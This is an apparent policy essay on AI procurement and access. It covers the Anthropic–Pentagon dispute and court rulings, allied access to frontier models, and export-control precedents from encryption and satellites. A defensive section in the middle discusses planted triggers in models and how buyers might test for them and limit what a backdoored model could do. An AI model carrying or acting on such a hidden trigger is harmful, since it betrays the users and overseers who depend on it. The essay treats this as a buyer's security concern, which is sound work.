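The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the department had already given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department also awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

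That autumn the department asked for a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. He then formalised it under two laws.

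The Pentagon argued that a supplier that objects to some missions might fail the military during one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who cited Anthropic's refusal and its ability to alter the model's safeguards and weights. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) supports the department, arguing that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

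Anthropic replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that operational decisions belong to the military and that it objected only to two broad areas of use. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons and thought existing law had not caught up with AI surveillance. Anthropic offered to keep supplying the department at nominal cost during a transition. It also called the designation a dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government.

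The courts split over the designation. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the designation under the narrower of the two laws and found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and nobody disputed that Anthropic had no back door into deployed copies. Lin also found that the government's threat to compel supply was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. But she accepted that the department could choose any vendor it liked.

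On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a 2018 procurement security law covering the risk that somebody might "manipulate" a product to deny its use. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority decided that manipulation needs no bad motive. Anthropic shapes what Claude will do whenever it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using an old version forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deceptive and subversive acts rather than the open enforcement of a contract. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, shares her concern.

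The Pentagon may therefore continue to remove Claude and bar it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The California ruling blocked the wider government ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with Anthropic (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still listed as open in November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

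The Pentagon's worry deserves weight, because a planning tool that refuses a task in the middle of an operation could get people killed, and the Pentagon could not have removed Claude from contractors' products by ending its own contract. But every developer of a closed model can change the next version, so this risk isn't specific to Anthropic. Anthropic differed from its competitors in the terms it would accept. Governments would do better to have a separate ground for excluding products with unsuitable terms from named systems. Officials could then keep such a product out of a weapons programme without treating its maker as a saboteur.

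### Checks before buying

The easiest things to check are who owns the supplier, which governments can give it orders, where its servers are and how long it keeps requests. Officials should also compare its usage terms with every planned use before they connect the model to anything important. The contract can require notice of changes, a period in which the old version stays available, and help moving to another supplier. Amodei offered several times during the negotiations to help the department move off Claude, but a contract term would have made that help mandatory. These contract terms cannot override an order from the supplier's government.

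Buyers of finished products also need to know which model the product uses. A contract can require the vendor to name the model and report any change to a different one. Testers can check the product's answers for patterns typical of a known model, but further training makes those patterns harder to recognize, so the buyer still depends on the vendor's honesty.

Technicians can check downloaded weights by calculating a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and comparing it with the one the developer published. They should choose a file format that holds only numbers, because some older formats can run code when they load. They can also run the model offline and log any attempt by the surrounding software to connect to the internet. These steps catch tampering and leaks, but not behaviour that the developer trained into the model.

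Finding that behaviour requires tests on the buyer's own work and in its own languages. If *n* typical requests produce no failures, testers can be 95 per cent confident that

failure rate < 3 ÷ *n*, approximately

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 0.1 per cent. An office that sends 100,000 similar requests a month could still see nearly 100 failures.

The formula also assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones, and a planted trigger would break that assumption. A trigger made of three words in a set order, from a vocabulary of 50,000, could be any of 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ combinations. Trying them all at 1,000 a second would take almost 4,000 years. Testers would do better to guess what an attacker would choose. They can change one detail at a time, such as the name of a ministry, a town or a date, and check whether the quality of the answers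 changes, much as CrowdStrike did with Tibet.

Since no test can rule out a hidden trigger, the buyer should also limit the damage a trigger could do. It can give the model only the files each task needs, scan the code it writes, and have a person approve payments and outgoing messages. A new version can behave differently from the one that passed, so a ministry that can't repeat the tests for every release should upgrade less often.

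## Securing access from allied suppliers

A state that needs frontier AI but has no developer of its own has few suppliers to choose from. Merchant counts 73 cutting-edge models released by the United States and China in 2024, and 13 by the rest of the world. An American ally that won't trust its secrets to a Chinese model must therefore get its top-tier AI from a handful of American companies, and the US government can restrict any of them. The ally can bargain for better terms, build a weaker model of its own, or spread its work over several suppliers, and the events of 2026 tested all three options.

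### How allies fared in 2026

Australia's first setback came when Anthropic chose no Australian organisations among the first Glasswing members, who received access to Mythos Preview on 7 April. Australia waited two months for access, according to an analysis from the United States Studies Centre. The delay did limited harm where Australians use the same software as everyone else, because they receive the fixes that American partners make, but a bank or power company that runs its own software got no such help.

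The June export order then barred all foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including citizens of allied countries. At the G7 summit in France, British Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), citing the New York Post, quotes an unnamed American official who called the idea "completely illogical". That objection is reasonable for citizens, since a hostile user in London could exploit a weak safeguard as easily as one anywhere else, but it fails for named organisations. Ten days later the US government approved more than 100 American companies and agencies for Mythos 5, and a British bank with equally good security would have been no more dangerous than an American one.

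On the day of those approvals, OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.6 would also go first to a small group of government-vetted organisations, which the United States Studies Centre describes as American. Allies therefore had no access to either company's newest models for a few days.

Britain also came close to losing early access to unreleased models. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carries a Reuters summary of a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AISI before release, and had reversed that decision by 11 October. The administration and the companies didn't immediately comment. If the report is right, American officials could interrupt an allied government's testing with an informal request, and Britain had no enforceable agreement to invoke in response.

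Washington lifted or relaxed each of these restrictions within months, but Leicht's *Cut Off* gives good reasons to expect more. Developers will hold back dangerous models and try to stop rivals from copying them. Computing power is also scarce. A software company can sell another licence at almost no cost, but an AI company needs chips for every answer, so serving a foreign customer may mean turning away an American one. The White House's doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power for more Mythos users support this argument. Leicht also expects Washington to use its control over access as leverage in unrelated disputes. Nobody has shown that the government withheld a model to win a trade concession, though it has tied other technology cooperation to trade.

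### Managed dependence

Merchant proposes "managed dependence" for Australia, in which the country accepts that frontier AI will come from the United States and makes the terms of access an explicit goal of policy. Australia would seek unrestricted access to the most capable models, at parity with what is available inside the United States, and want American companies to provide reliable inference on Australian soil for sensitive work.

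Merchant proposes three sets of negotiations.

| Other party | What Australia would ask for | What it could offer |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Exemption from export controls on frontier models | Processed minerals, trusted sites for training, joint testing |
| American developers | Prompt access to new models, including on classified systems; equal treatment and a price ceiling for Australian customers | Sites for training, national security tests |
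| American cloud companies | Commitments on capacity, continuity and price | Land, energy and planning approval |

The request for an exemption has a precedent in AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. The US government certified that Australia's export controls were comparable to its own, which made licence-free defence trade possible. Merchant wants a similar exemption for frontier models.

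Parity is harder to define. Most Americans could not use Mythos Preview either, so Australians might have gained nothing from a promise to treat them like Americans. A workable clause would give similar organisations the same access. For example, when American power companies get a model, Australian power companies that meet the same security standard would get it too. Access "without restriction" would be more than developers give most of their American customers.

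The negotiations should also help protect Australia's existing access, because cutting it off would be politically harder once Washington has publicly called Australia a vital partner and American companies have built expensive data centres there. The June order is discouraging evidence, since it applied to Australians despite decades of defence ties and a minerals framework agreed with President Trump eight months earlier. Merchant, writing in August, concedes that Australia's assets don't yet provide the leverage it needs, so the June order did not test the full strategy. Even so, close ties seem more likely to influence decisions that officials make slowly, such as who joins the next access programme, than an order issued within days of a model's release.

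### Bargaining with minerals, sites and testing

Merchant argues that an asset gives a country leverage if the AI supply chain can't work without it, engineers can't design it out, and few other countries can supply it. Merchant rejects threats to withhold anything, since Washington values Australia's assets partly because it trusts Australia. This "cooperative leverage" doesn't depend on a minerals embargo, which would be slow to take effect, but it is weaker because Washington can accept the minerals and still refuse to supply the models.

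Minerals are the most developed of the three assets. Chip makers need gallium, and data-centre equipment contains rare-earth magnets. China produces about 98 per cent of the world's gallium and banned exports of it in December 2024, so the United States wants processed material from elsewhere.

| Mineral | Australia's projected share of processed supply outside China |
|---|---|
| Neodymium and praseodymium (rare earths), 2030 | about 68% |
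| Dysprosium and terbium (rare earths), 2030 | about 40% |
| Gallium, 2028–29 | about 32%, or 55% with a second plant |
| Lithium, 2030 | about 14% |

The first row includes production that Australian companies own abroad. Merchant considers the share in that row the only one large enough to bargain with today, and recommends the second gallium plant, at Pinjarra in Western Australia, to create another.

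These are forecasts that assume every announced project opens on time and runs at full capacity. The 32 per cent for gallium assumes that the first plant, at Wagerup, produces 100 tonnes a year, which implies a total of about 312 tonnes outside China. If Wagerup stayed at the 60 tonnes planned for its first phase, Australia's share would be

60 ÷ (312 − 40) ≈ 22%

A negotiator who promised a third of the supply and delivered a fifth would have lost much of the leverage.

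Data-centre sites are valuable because American companies are short of power. In Virginia, a new data centre can wait four to seven years for a grid connection. But many countries offer sites for inference. Large American cloud companies have disclosed plans to invest about US$36.2 billion in India, US$18.1 billion in Japan and US$16.5 billion in Australia. Merchant therefore wants Australia to host the *training* of frontier models, which Washington would allow in far fewer countries. Along with the investment, Australia would have to guard some of the world's most valuable unreleased weights against foreign spies, without necessarily gaining any right to use them.

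Leicht favours a harder bargain: a country offers an AI company cheap energy in return for a contractual guarantee of access to frontier AI. If the company broke its promise, the host could cut the power and leave the company's data centre idle. That risk would give the company a strong reason to lobby against any order from Washington to break the promise. The lobbying is more useful than the threat itself, because cutting the power would also stop any local hospital or ministry that used the data centre, and a company under a lawful order would argue that it had no choice.

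Sites can also be unpopular at home. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) describes mass protests in the Philippines against a proposed American-backed technology hub the size of about 3,000 football fields. A government that offers land in exchange for access needs the consent of nearby residents, or a later government may cancel the deal.

Testing is the cheapest asset and the easiest to replace. Australia's AI Safety Institute has about A$7.5 million a year, compared with the equivalent of A$132 million for Britain's AISI. Merchant sensibly wants the Australian institute to focus on testing models for national security risks, with help from the country's cyber intelligence agency. It could also organise joint tests within Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

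AISI's trouble with access is a warning for this plan. Britain spends almost 18 times as much as Australia, yet Washington reportedly asked developers to keep new models from AISI's testers. The reversal may mean that someone valued the testers' work, but no public explanation confirms this. Australia would do better to start with Chinese open-weight models, which Merchant also wants the allies to test together. Anyone can download these models, so Australia's institute could test them without permission and offer Washington something useful before asking for access to American models.

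### A national model below the frontier

The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* (2026) argues that Australia should build its own AI model. It was published on 1 July, the day Fable 5 returned. The model would be weaker than the best American ones, but it would keep core government, payments, the power grid and defence running if access to those were cut off. The article compares it to a strategic fuel reserve. Under its proposal, the government would take a stake in an Australian developer, become its main customer, and require foreign data-centre companies to set aside some of their computing power for Australian use.

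This plan follows France's example. Three French researchers founded Mistral in 2023, and in December 2025 the armed forces ministry signed an agreement for it to supply AI across the defence establishment. The systems must run on French-controlled infrastructure, and the data must stay under French jurisdiction. The agreement shows that a government can find serious uses for a model less capable than the leading ones. Australia might still be unable to create a comparable company, since France backed its national AI effort with a pledge of €109 billion.

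Merchant argues that a national model would be useless to Australia whether or not it has access to frontier AI, because importing is cheaper than building while access lasts, and the national model would be too far behind to replace what Australia lost if access ended. Merchant cites an estimate of about US$500 billion for frontier development, and judges that a proposed A$5 billion programme of government-owned "AI factories" would at best buy something weaker. The United States Studies Centre gives a much lower figure, a forecast that training one frontier model will cost more than US$1 billion by 2027, but this appears to leave out most of what a country would need to stay at the frontier year after year. The Centre also notes that France, Japan, South Korea, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates have all invested heavily without matching the leading American or Chinese models.

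This is convincing for network defence, where an attacker may have the better model, but much less so for tax processing or hospital triage, because a weaker model could do most of that work during a cut-off.

Australia doesn't have to train a national model for those jobs. Mistral and some American and Chinese companies publish open-weight models. Australia could download several, test them and keep them ready on machines its own officials operate. That would provide most of the protection of a fuel reserve, and the government would pay only for chips, electricity and a small staff. A national developer would also supply new versions if foreign companies stopped publishing weights, and would employ engineers who know how to adapt models. Those benefits may justify some public money, but the government should compare paying for a national developer with keeping a stock of downloaded models,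 not with having no fallback.

The article's demand for reserved computing power has a gap, because an American order could still reach the company that operates the reserved machines.

### Switching among several suppliers

Ren Ito, a former Japanese diplomat and co-founder of the Japanese company Sakana AI, also rejects national champions in *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US* (2026). He argues that any model's lead soon disappears, so a country gains more from being able to evaluate many models and move work among them, which he calls "optionality, not ownership". If a government can switch easily, a supplier or foreign state gains little by cutting off one model.

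The first two weeks of the June cut-off support the argument, because the order covered only two models and customers could move to a competitor or to Anthropic's older ones. An office that had already tested a second model would have lost very little. OpenAI's restricted launch then showed a weakness in the plan for the top tier, because one government had influence over both suppliers.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let *g* be the chance that Washington restricts all American suppliers in a given year, *c* the chance that any one company withdraws for its own reasons, and *n* the number of American suppliers. Then

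chance of losing them all = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *c*ⁿ

With invented values of 3 per cent for *g* and 5 per cent for *c*, the results are as follows.

| American suppliers | Chance of losing them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% |
| 2 | 3.2% |
| 3 | 3.0% |

A second supplier removes most of the risk from companies, and a third hardly helps. If a buyer with two American suppliers added a French one, and the same two risks arose independently in France, the chance of losing all three would fall to about 0.25 per cent. The buyer would still have a weaker model during an American cut-off, so switching protects ordinary services well but is a poor way to protect access to frontier AI.

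Maintaining alternatives also takes work, because staff must keep each one connected and repeat their tests when versions change. Ito also wants governments to judge models without relying on foreign companies or states. For unreleased closed models, this requires the same access that Britain nearly lost.

### The British parliamentary report

Britain has tried more of these methods than most countries, so its experience is a useful test of them. On 7 July the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Science diplomacy* (2026). According to Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty*, the report cited the June order as evidence that Britain could lose important technologies "at the whim of a foreign government". The committee also cited the later limits on OpenAI's models, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

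The committee mainly criticised the government's idea of sovereignty as leverage, which holds that Britain can have a sovereign capability without owning every layer beneath it, provided it has something that partners need. Computer Weekly reports that the committee found this idea inadequate and advised that Britain cannot rely on its allies. The events of June support the criticism, because Starmer's request reportedly failed even though Britain had a respected testing institute, agreements with leading developers and a close alliance with Washington.

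MPs also found that nobody outside government could tell what the policy was. The 2021 "own, collaborate, access" scheme no longer appears in the current government's publications, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*, and there is no list of countries Britain would cooperate with. Ministers have declined, on security grounds, to list the capabilities they consider sovereign. The committee replied that this secrecy probably hides nothing from Russia or China but leaves British companies "in the dark". It wanted ministers to explain how they would balance domestic capability, dependence on trusted partners and wider networks of allies.

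The committee is right about publishing the broad categories, because a company can't invest in a capability if it doesn't know that the government wants it. But ministers have a reason to keep a detailed list of weaknesses secret, because an adversary could use it to choose which supplier to attack.

The day before the committee presented its findings to the Commons, the technology secretary named frontier models, chips and compute as layers where she would like sovereign capability, according to the committee's statement recorded in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee*. The committee welcomed the clarity, but these are among the most expensive layers to build, and wanting all three leaves open which dependence Britain would accept.

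Another Commons committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, returned to the subject in November. Its *China and the UK economy* (2026) proposes red, amber and green zones for trade with China, with "sovereign and allied capabilities" in the red zone. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of legal powers to obtain models among the gaps in British AI law. A statute could require developers to let AISI test a model before selling it in Britain. This would give companies a legal reason to resist an informal American request, but they could also respond by releasing the model in Britain later or not at all.

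### Technology deals and memoranda

The United States has signed technology prosperity deals, which are frameworks for cooperation on critical and emerging technologies, with Britain, Japan and South Korea. Merchant describes them as variations on one template with generic language. The British deal was particularly weak because it depended on progress in unrelated trade talks and Washington could suspend it as a penalty. Australia and the United States agreed in October 2025 to develop their own deal but had not finished it by August 2026. Merchant wants the Australian deal to stand alone and to name access to frontier AI as a priority.

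Memoranda with developers are more specific, but they contain few commitments on access. Australia's memorandum with Anthropic covers safety research, economic data and forecasts of infrastructure needs. Britain has memoranda with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, in which each company commits to deploying AI within government. In Merchant's reading, even the British memoranda only partly address secure government use and don't cover the country's wider market.

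A better memorandum could help with decisions a company makes for itself, such as prices and which countries get a model first. It could not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because no company can promise a foreign ministry that it will disobey its own government. Foreign governments can limit US government action only through an agreement with Washington.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

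The largest agreement among allies is Pax Silica, an American-led coalition to secure the AI supply chain. Lokmat Times reported that seven countries, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia, adopted its founding declaration in December 2025. The *Pax Silica Declaration* includes frontier models among the areas for partnership, but its signatories commit only to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". That wording sets no deadline, does not define a trusted partner and provides no remedy for one that loses access.

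The United States, which leads the coalition, described it in stronger terms at a signing in February 2026. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said "we say no to weaponised dependency", according to Central Chronicle's *US says 'Pax Silica' declaration rejects weaponised dependency*. Four months later, the June order cut off every member's citizens.

The order was still in force on 25 June, when 35 countries signed a further Pax Silica declaration, on AI opportunity. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports Helberg's view that governments should see AI mainly through "the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction. Asked about Anthropic, a State Department representative said that American technology dominance was compatible with protecting critical technologies. Helberg added that releasing advanced models carefully protects America's partners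 from attack. That is a fair reason for a short delay, but partners also need the models to find flaws in their own systems.

By then Pax Silica had 24 members. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean assesses the coalition favourably overall, but acknowledges criticism that it is non-binding and centred on the United States, and finds few tangible results. Bean warns that it will fail in its aims if partners don't see clear benefits.

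On 15 November, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives the fullest account. The signatories agreed that "sensitive technologies" needing protection are those whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage, and that "critical infrastructure" includes the ports, energy networks and digital systems whose disruption would seriously harm a member's economy or essential services. The two descriptions correspond roughly to the outward and inward decisions, and could help allies draw up compatible lists.

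The declaration proposes five working groups, on:

- policies that encourage innovation
- adoption of AI in important industries
- cooperation across the supply chain
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of AI

None of these is specifically about access to frontier models, though the groups on supply chains and security could take it up. The signatories stressed the importance of mutually beneficial access to new technologies. But Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the agreement as political cooperation that does not automatically create tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations. Any practical measures depend on later decisions by each government.

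Signing the declaration gave Singapore little protection. The day after the signing, the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule adding Singapore to the places that need a licence for advanced American chips. The US government may have had good evidence of diversion to China through Singapore, and nothing in the declaration prevented it from acting. The Netherlands, a Pax Silica member whose chip-making machines are among the hardest parts of the supply chain to replace, was not one of the ten signatories.

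| Agreement | What it offers on access to frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Technology prosperity deals | General cooperation |
| Britain's memoranda with developers | Deployment within government |
| Australia's memorandum with Anthropic | No access terms |
| Pax Silica Declaration | An "endeavor" to give trusted partners access |
| San Francisco Declaration | Recognition that access is important |

None of them guarantees access.

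### China's objection

Chinese officials object to these coalitions in principle. In September, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about an American pilot project in Panama to verify the origin and handling of cargo for AI supply chains. A spokesperson replied that such groupings hold back progress in Latin America and the rest of the Global South, and that all countries should develop AI openly together, according to Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026). A commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, calls the ten signatories an "exclusive small circle". It argues that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the members' companies of customers.

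The argument about costs has some force, because Chinese open-weight models are cheap and capable, and a country that refused all of them would pay more for ordinary work. But the declaration doesn't require signatories to refuse them, and Singapore already uses both Chinese and American technology. China's appeal to openness is also hard to reconcile with its ban on gallium exports and its proposed controls on AI. A state choosing between the two powers should assume that either may restrict what it sells.

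The objection still matters to a small country, because Beijing could treat membership as a hostile act and retaliate through trade. Before signing, a government should ask what it would get in return. If it would get seats in five working groups but no promise of access, it has reason to bargain for more.

### What a guarantee would need

Washington won't give up its power to act in an emergency, but an ally could ask for a guarantee that limits how Washington uses that power. When the US government approves a class of American organisations for a restricted model, allied organisations on an agreed list could qualify within a fixed number of days. Washington could also agree to consult the ally before renewing any suspension, and to let the ally keep using weights it already holds during a dispute.

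The value of such terms would depend on the case. A 14-day limit in an agreement with Anthropic would have cut Australia's wait for Mythos Preview from about eight weeks to two, provided the US government didn't object. The same limit in an agreement with the US government would have made no difference in June, because the government lifted the controls four days after approving the first American organisations. Britain would have gained more that month from a right to keep weights it already held.

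A country with no scarce minerals, spare power or respected testing institute has little to trade for guaranteed access, but it can still help its own organisations use existing programmes. Its government could pay for the account security and staff training that a water company or hospital network needs to qualify for Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber programmes, or fund a local security firm to serve organisations that don't qualify. This wouldn't protect them from a government order cutting off access, but it could shorten their wait for the next restricted model without requiring a treaty.

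## Weighing security against innovation and openness

A government that restricts an AI technology gains some security but loses some sales, research and goodwill. These gains and losses fall on different people, so officials need to estimate each one before comparing them.

### What a restriction gains

Most restrictions delay the spread of a technology rather than stop it. The US National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found that US export controls on encryption were mainly meant to delay its spread. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually read fewer foreign messages whatever they did. The benefit of restricting an AI model is how much longer an adversary takes to get the capability. If the adversary can already download an equivalent, there is no benefit, however dangerous the model is.

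Delay also gives defenders time to repair their systems, but this only helps those who can use the time. A browser maker with access to a restricted model can find flaws and send out updates before attackers catch up, while a water company with no access and nobody to install updates is no safer after six months than at the start.

Protecting secrets can give a developer a longer-lasting advantage. A rival that can't copy the developer's weights or training methods has to use its own chips and researchers' time to match them. The advantage ends when somebody publishes the same idea or discovers it independently.

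Licensing also lets officials learn from applications what companies are making. But the US Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) warned that foreign satellite makers respond to strict controls by avoiding American parts, which leaves the US government knowing less about what they are building.

### What it costs

Companies usually describe the cost as lost sales. Elwell (2000), in *Export Controls*, a report for the US Congress, explains why the loss to the whole economy is smaller. The people and equipment that would have served foreign customers do other work instead, though somewhat less productively. From studies of other trade barriers, Elwell estimated that

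national loss = lost export sales × 0.05 to 0.35

A 1995 study estimated that all American controls together reduced the country's exports by $10 billion to $40 billion. That implies a loss to the economy of $0.5 billion to $14 billion, or at most 0.2 per cent of its size.

The fraction may be low for AI while computing power is scarce, because chips that would have served foreign customers can serve domestic ones. It would be much higher if a developer had to switch a model off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

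Damage to research is harder to measure. *Export Controls and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Van Atta, Bittmann and colleagues, 2008), a study for the Pentagon, found that some American companies had stopped hiring foreign nationals because complying with the deemed-export rules was too risky. It also found that makers of advanced materials had become reluctant to take Pentagon research money, since the military rules could then cover the resulting products. AI developers employ many foreign researchers, so the first effect could hurt them badly. The second matters to governments that want developers to volunteer for joint testing, because companies will cooperate less if doing so leads to tighter controls.

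Restricting access also has drawbacks that don't appear in a developer's accounts. Defenders without access repair their systems later, and firms with access gain an advantage over competitors. Foreign customers may switch suppliers permanently or pay for onshore hosting as insurance.

### Encryption in the 1990s

In the early 1990s, American law treated most software that could keep messages secret as a munition. From 1992, companies could export mass-market programs much more easily if the encryption keys were only 40 bits long. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A computer that tried 100 million keys a second could try all possible 40-bit keys in about three hours, but would need about 23 years to try all possible 56-bit keys.

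The National Research Council concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide. American companies made more than half of all information technology sales, and very few foreign companies built encryption into ordinary software. But major powers wrote their own encryption, which the controls couldn't prevent. The council noted that few Americans used encryption either, so the controls were probably only part of the reason it spread slowly.

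Later experience supports that doubt. The Clinton administration lifted most of the controls around the end of the decade, and by October 2000 companies could export encryption immediately to the European Union and eight other countries, according to the government's *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000). The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reports that this did minimal harm to intelligence collection because encryption was expensive, slow and difficult to set up. Those obstacles had probably protected intelligence collection at least as well as the export controls had.

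The controls also weakened security in the United States. Netscape offered a web browser with strong encryption in shops and a weaker version online, where foreigners could download it. Most Americans downloaded the weaker version because it was easier to get. In another case, intruders copied computer files at a multinational company's office in China, where export rules had hampered the company's use of encryption. Many servers kept supporting the weak "export-grade" encryption after the rules ended, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force connections to about 8 per cent of the most popular secure websites to use it.

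Foreign companies meanwhile filled the gap. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. At least 167 used strong encryption. An industry group that opposed the controls paid for part of the survey, and most of the new information came from web pages, so the totals show what companies advertised. The National Research Council had noted that the researchers for an earlier edition obtained fewer than a tenth of the products they listed. Brokat, a German company, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers and won half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so American firms had lost far more than encryption sales.

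Nobody could say how much the controls cost overall. The National Research Council found that plausible estimates of the affected market differed by a factor of more than 100. Cost estimates also varied widely for key escrow, a related policy under which a third party would keep a spare key for the authorities. *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* (McCullagh, 1998) reported that the institute expected export controls to cost up to $96 billion over five years, and $140 billion with key escrow, implying that escrow would add about $9 billion a year. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that key escrow would cost consumers $0.2 billion to $2 billion a year.

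### Satellites and the munitions list

In 1996 a Chinese rocket failed while carrying an American-built satellite. The US government later fined two American manufacturers heavily for allegedly helping China investigate this failure and an earlier one. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, explains that the violations mainly concerned the rockets, since the advice might have helped China build missiles. Congress nevertheless blamed the relaxed controls on satellites. In March 1999 it moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's dual-use list back to the munitions list, which the State Department runs under stricter rules known as ITAR.

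The American share of the market then fell. Satellite Today (2000) published the industry's complaint within eighteen months, and that December the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that even some of the law's strongest supporters thought Congress might have gone too far. Later estimates differ greatly, including those in The Space Review, an online magazine, and in a 2007 study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory, which Hoffner quotes.

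| Source | What it measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite Today | Contracts for commercial geostationary satellites | 75% (1995–99) | 38% (January to July 2000) |
| The Space Review | Average share of commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% (before 1999) | 50% |
| Air Force study, quoted by Hoffner | Share of world satellite manufacturing | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) |
| Van Atta and colleagues | Share held by main contractors | 68% (1995–99) | 58% (2000–06) |

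The fall was therefore between 10 and 37 percentage points, depending on the measure and the years. How much of it the controls caused is still in dispute.

Space companies surveyed for the Air Force study reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006 because of licensing problems, about 17 per cent of the American industry's foreign sales. The Canadian operator Telesat had bought fifteen satellites from American companies before 1999. It bought its next three from a European company and told the American seller that export controls were the reason.

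Van Atta and colleagues found no compelling case that the controls caused the decline. So few satellites are launched each year that the American share swings widely, from 37 per cent in 2005 to 75 per cent in 2006. Demand had slumped worldwide, and two European manufacturers had entered the market aggressively in the mid-1990s. Telesat was the only major customer that had left for good. Arabsat also blamed the controls for its decision not to buy American satellites, but it had never bought one.

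Hoffner adds that the American share reached 69 per cent in 2013, when the munitions rules still applied. Companies record a satellite's revenue in the year it is launched, usually at least three years after the order. Much of the revenue from 1996 to 1998 came from satellites ordered under earlier munitions controls, so those years are a poor baseline. European firms did advertise "ITAR-free" satellites, but the best-selling one turned out to contain controlled American parts.

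The controls probably reduced sales somewhat, since companies and at least one large customer said so, but the fall in market share is a bad measure of the size of the loss. If the survey's $2.35 billion is right, Elwell's fractions give a national loss of roughly $120 million to $820 million over four years.

That is a modest sum for the United States, but the Departments of Defense and State found that keeping ordinary satellites on the munitions list brought "no noticeable benefit to national security", because buyers could get equivalents elsewhere. They still wanted some control, as even an ordinary satellite could give a country with little experience in space its first military communications. In 2014 the government moved most commercial satellites back to the dual-use list but kept the ban on selling them to China.

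### How far the precedents fit AI

AI models resemble encryption software in that anyone can copy them perfectly at almost no cost. Both also protect domestic users, so a rule that makes developers ship a weaker product can hurt the country that imposes it. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 is a small modern example, since it also blocks some harmless programming requests.

Frontier models, however, are much harder to imitate than encryption products. A few programmers could build an encryption product from published mathematics, but a frontier model needs enormous amounts of computing power, and governments can restrict the chips. The developer of a hosted model also keeps control of it, and can give each customer different safeguards and change them later. Netscape had to distribute two versions of its product and rely on people to choose the right one. A control on a closed frontier model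 can therefore delay an adversary more than the encryption controls did. Once comparable weights are public, the encryption case becomes the better guide to what a control can achieve.

The satellite market is closer to AI in its small number of suppliers and in how much buyers worry about reliability. The main difference is that a satellite customer that changes supplier is committed for years, while an office can switch AI models in days and switch back just as quickly. AI companies could therefore lose customers and win them back faster than satellite makers did.

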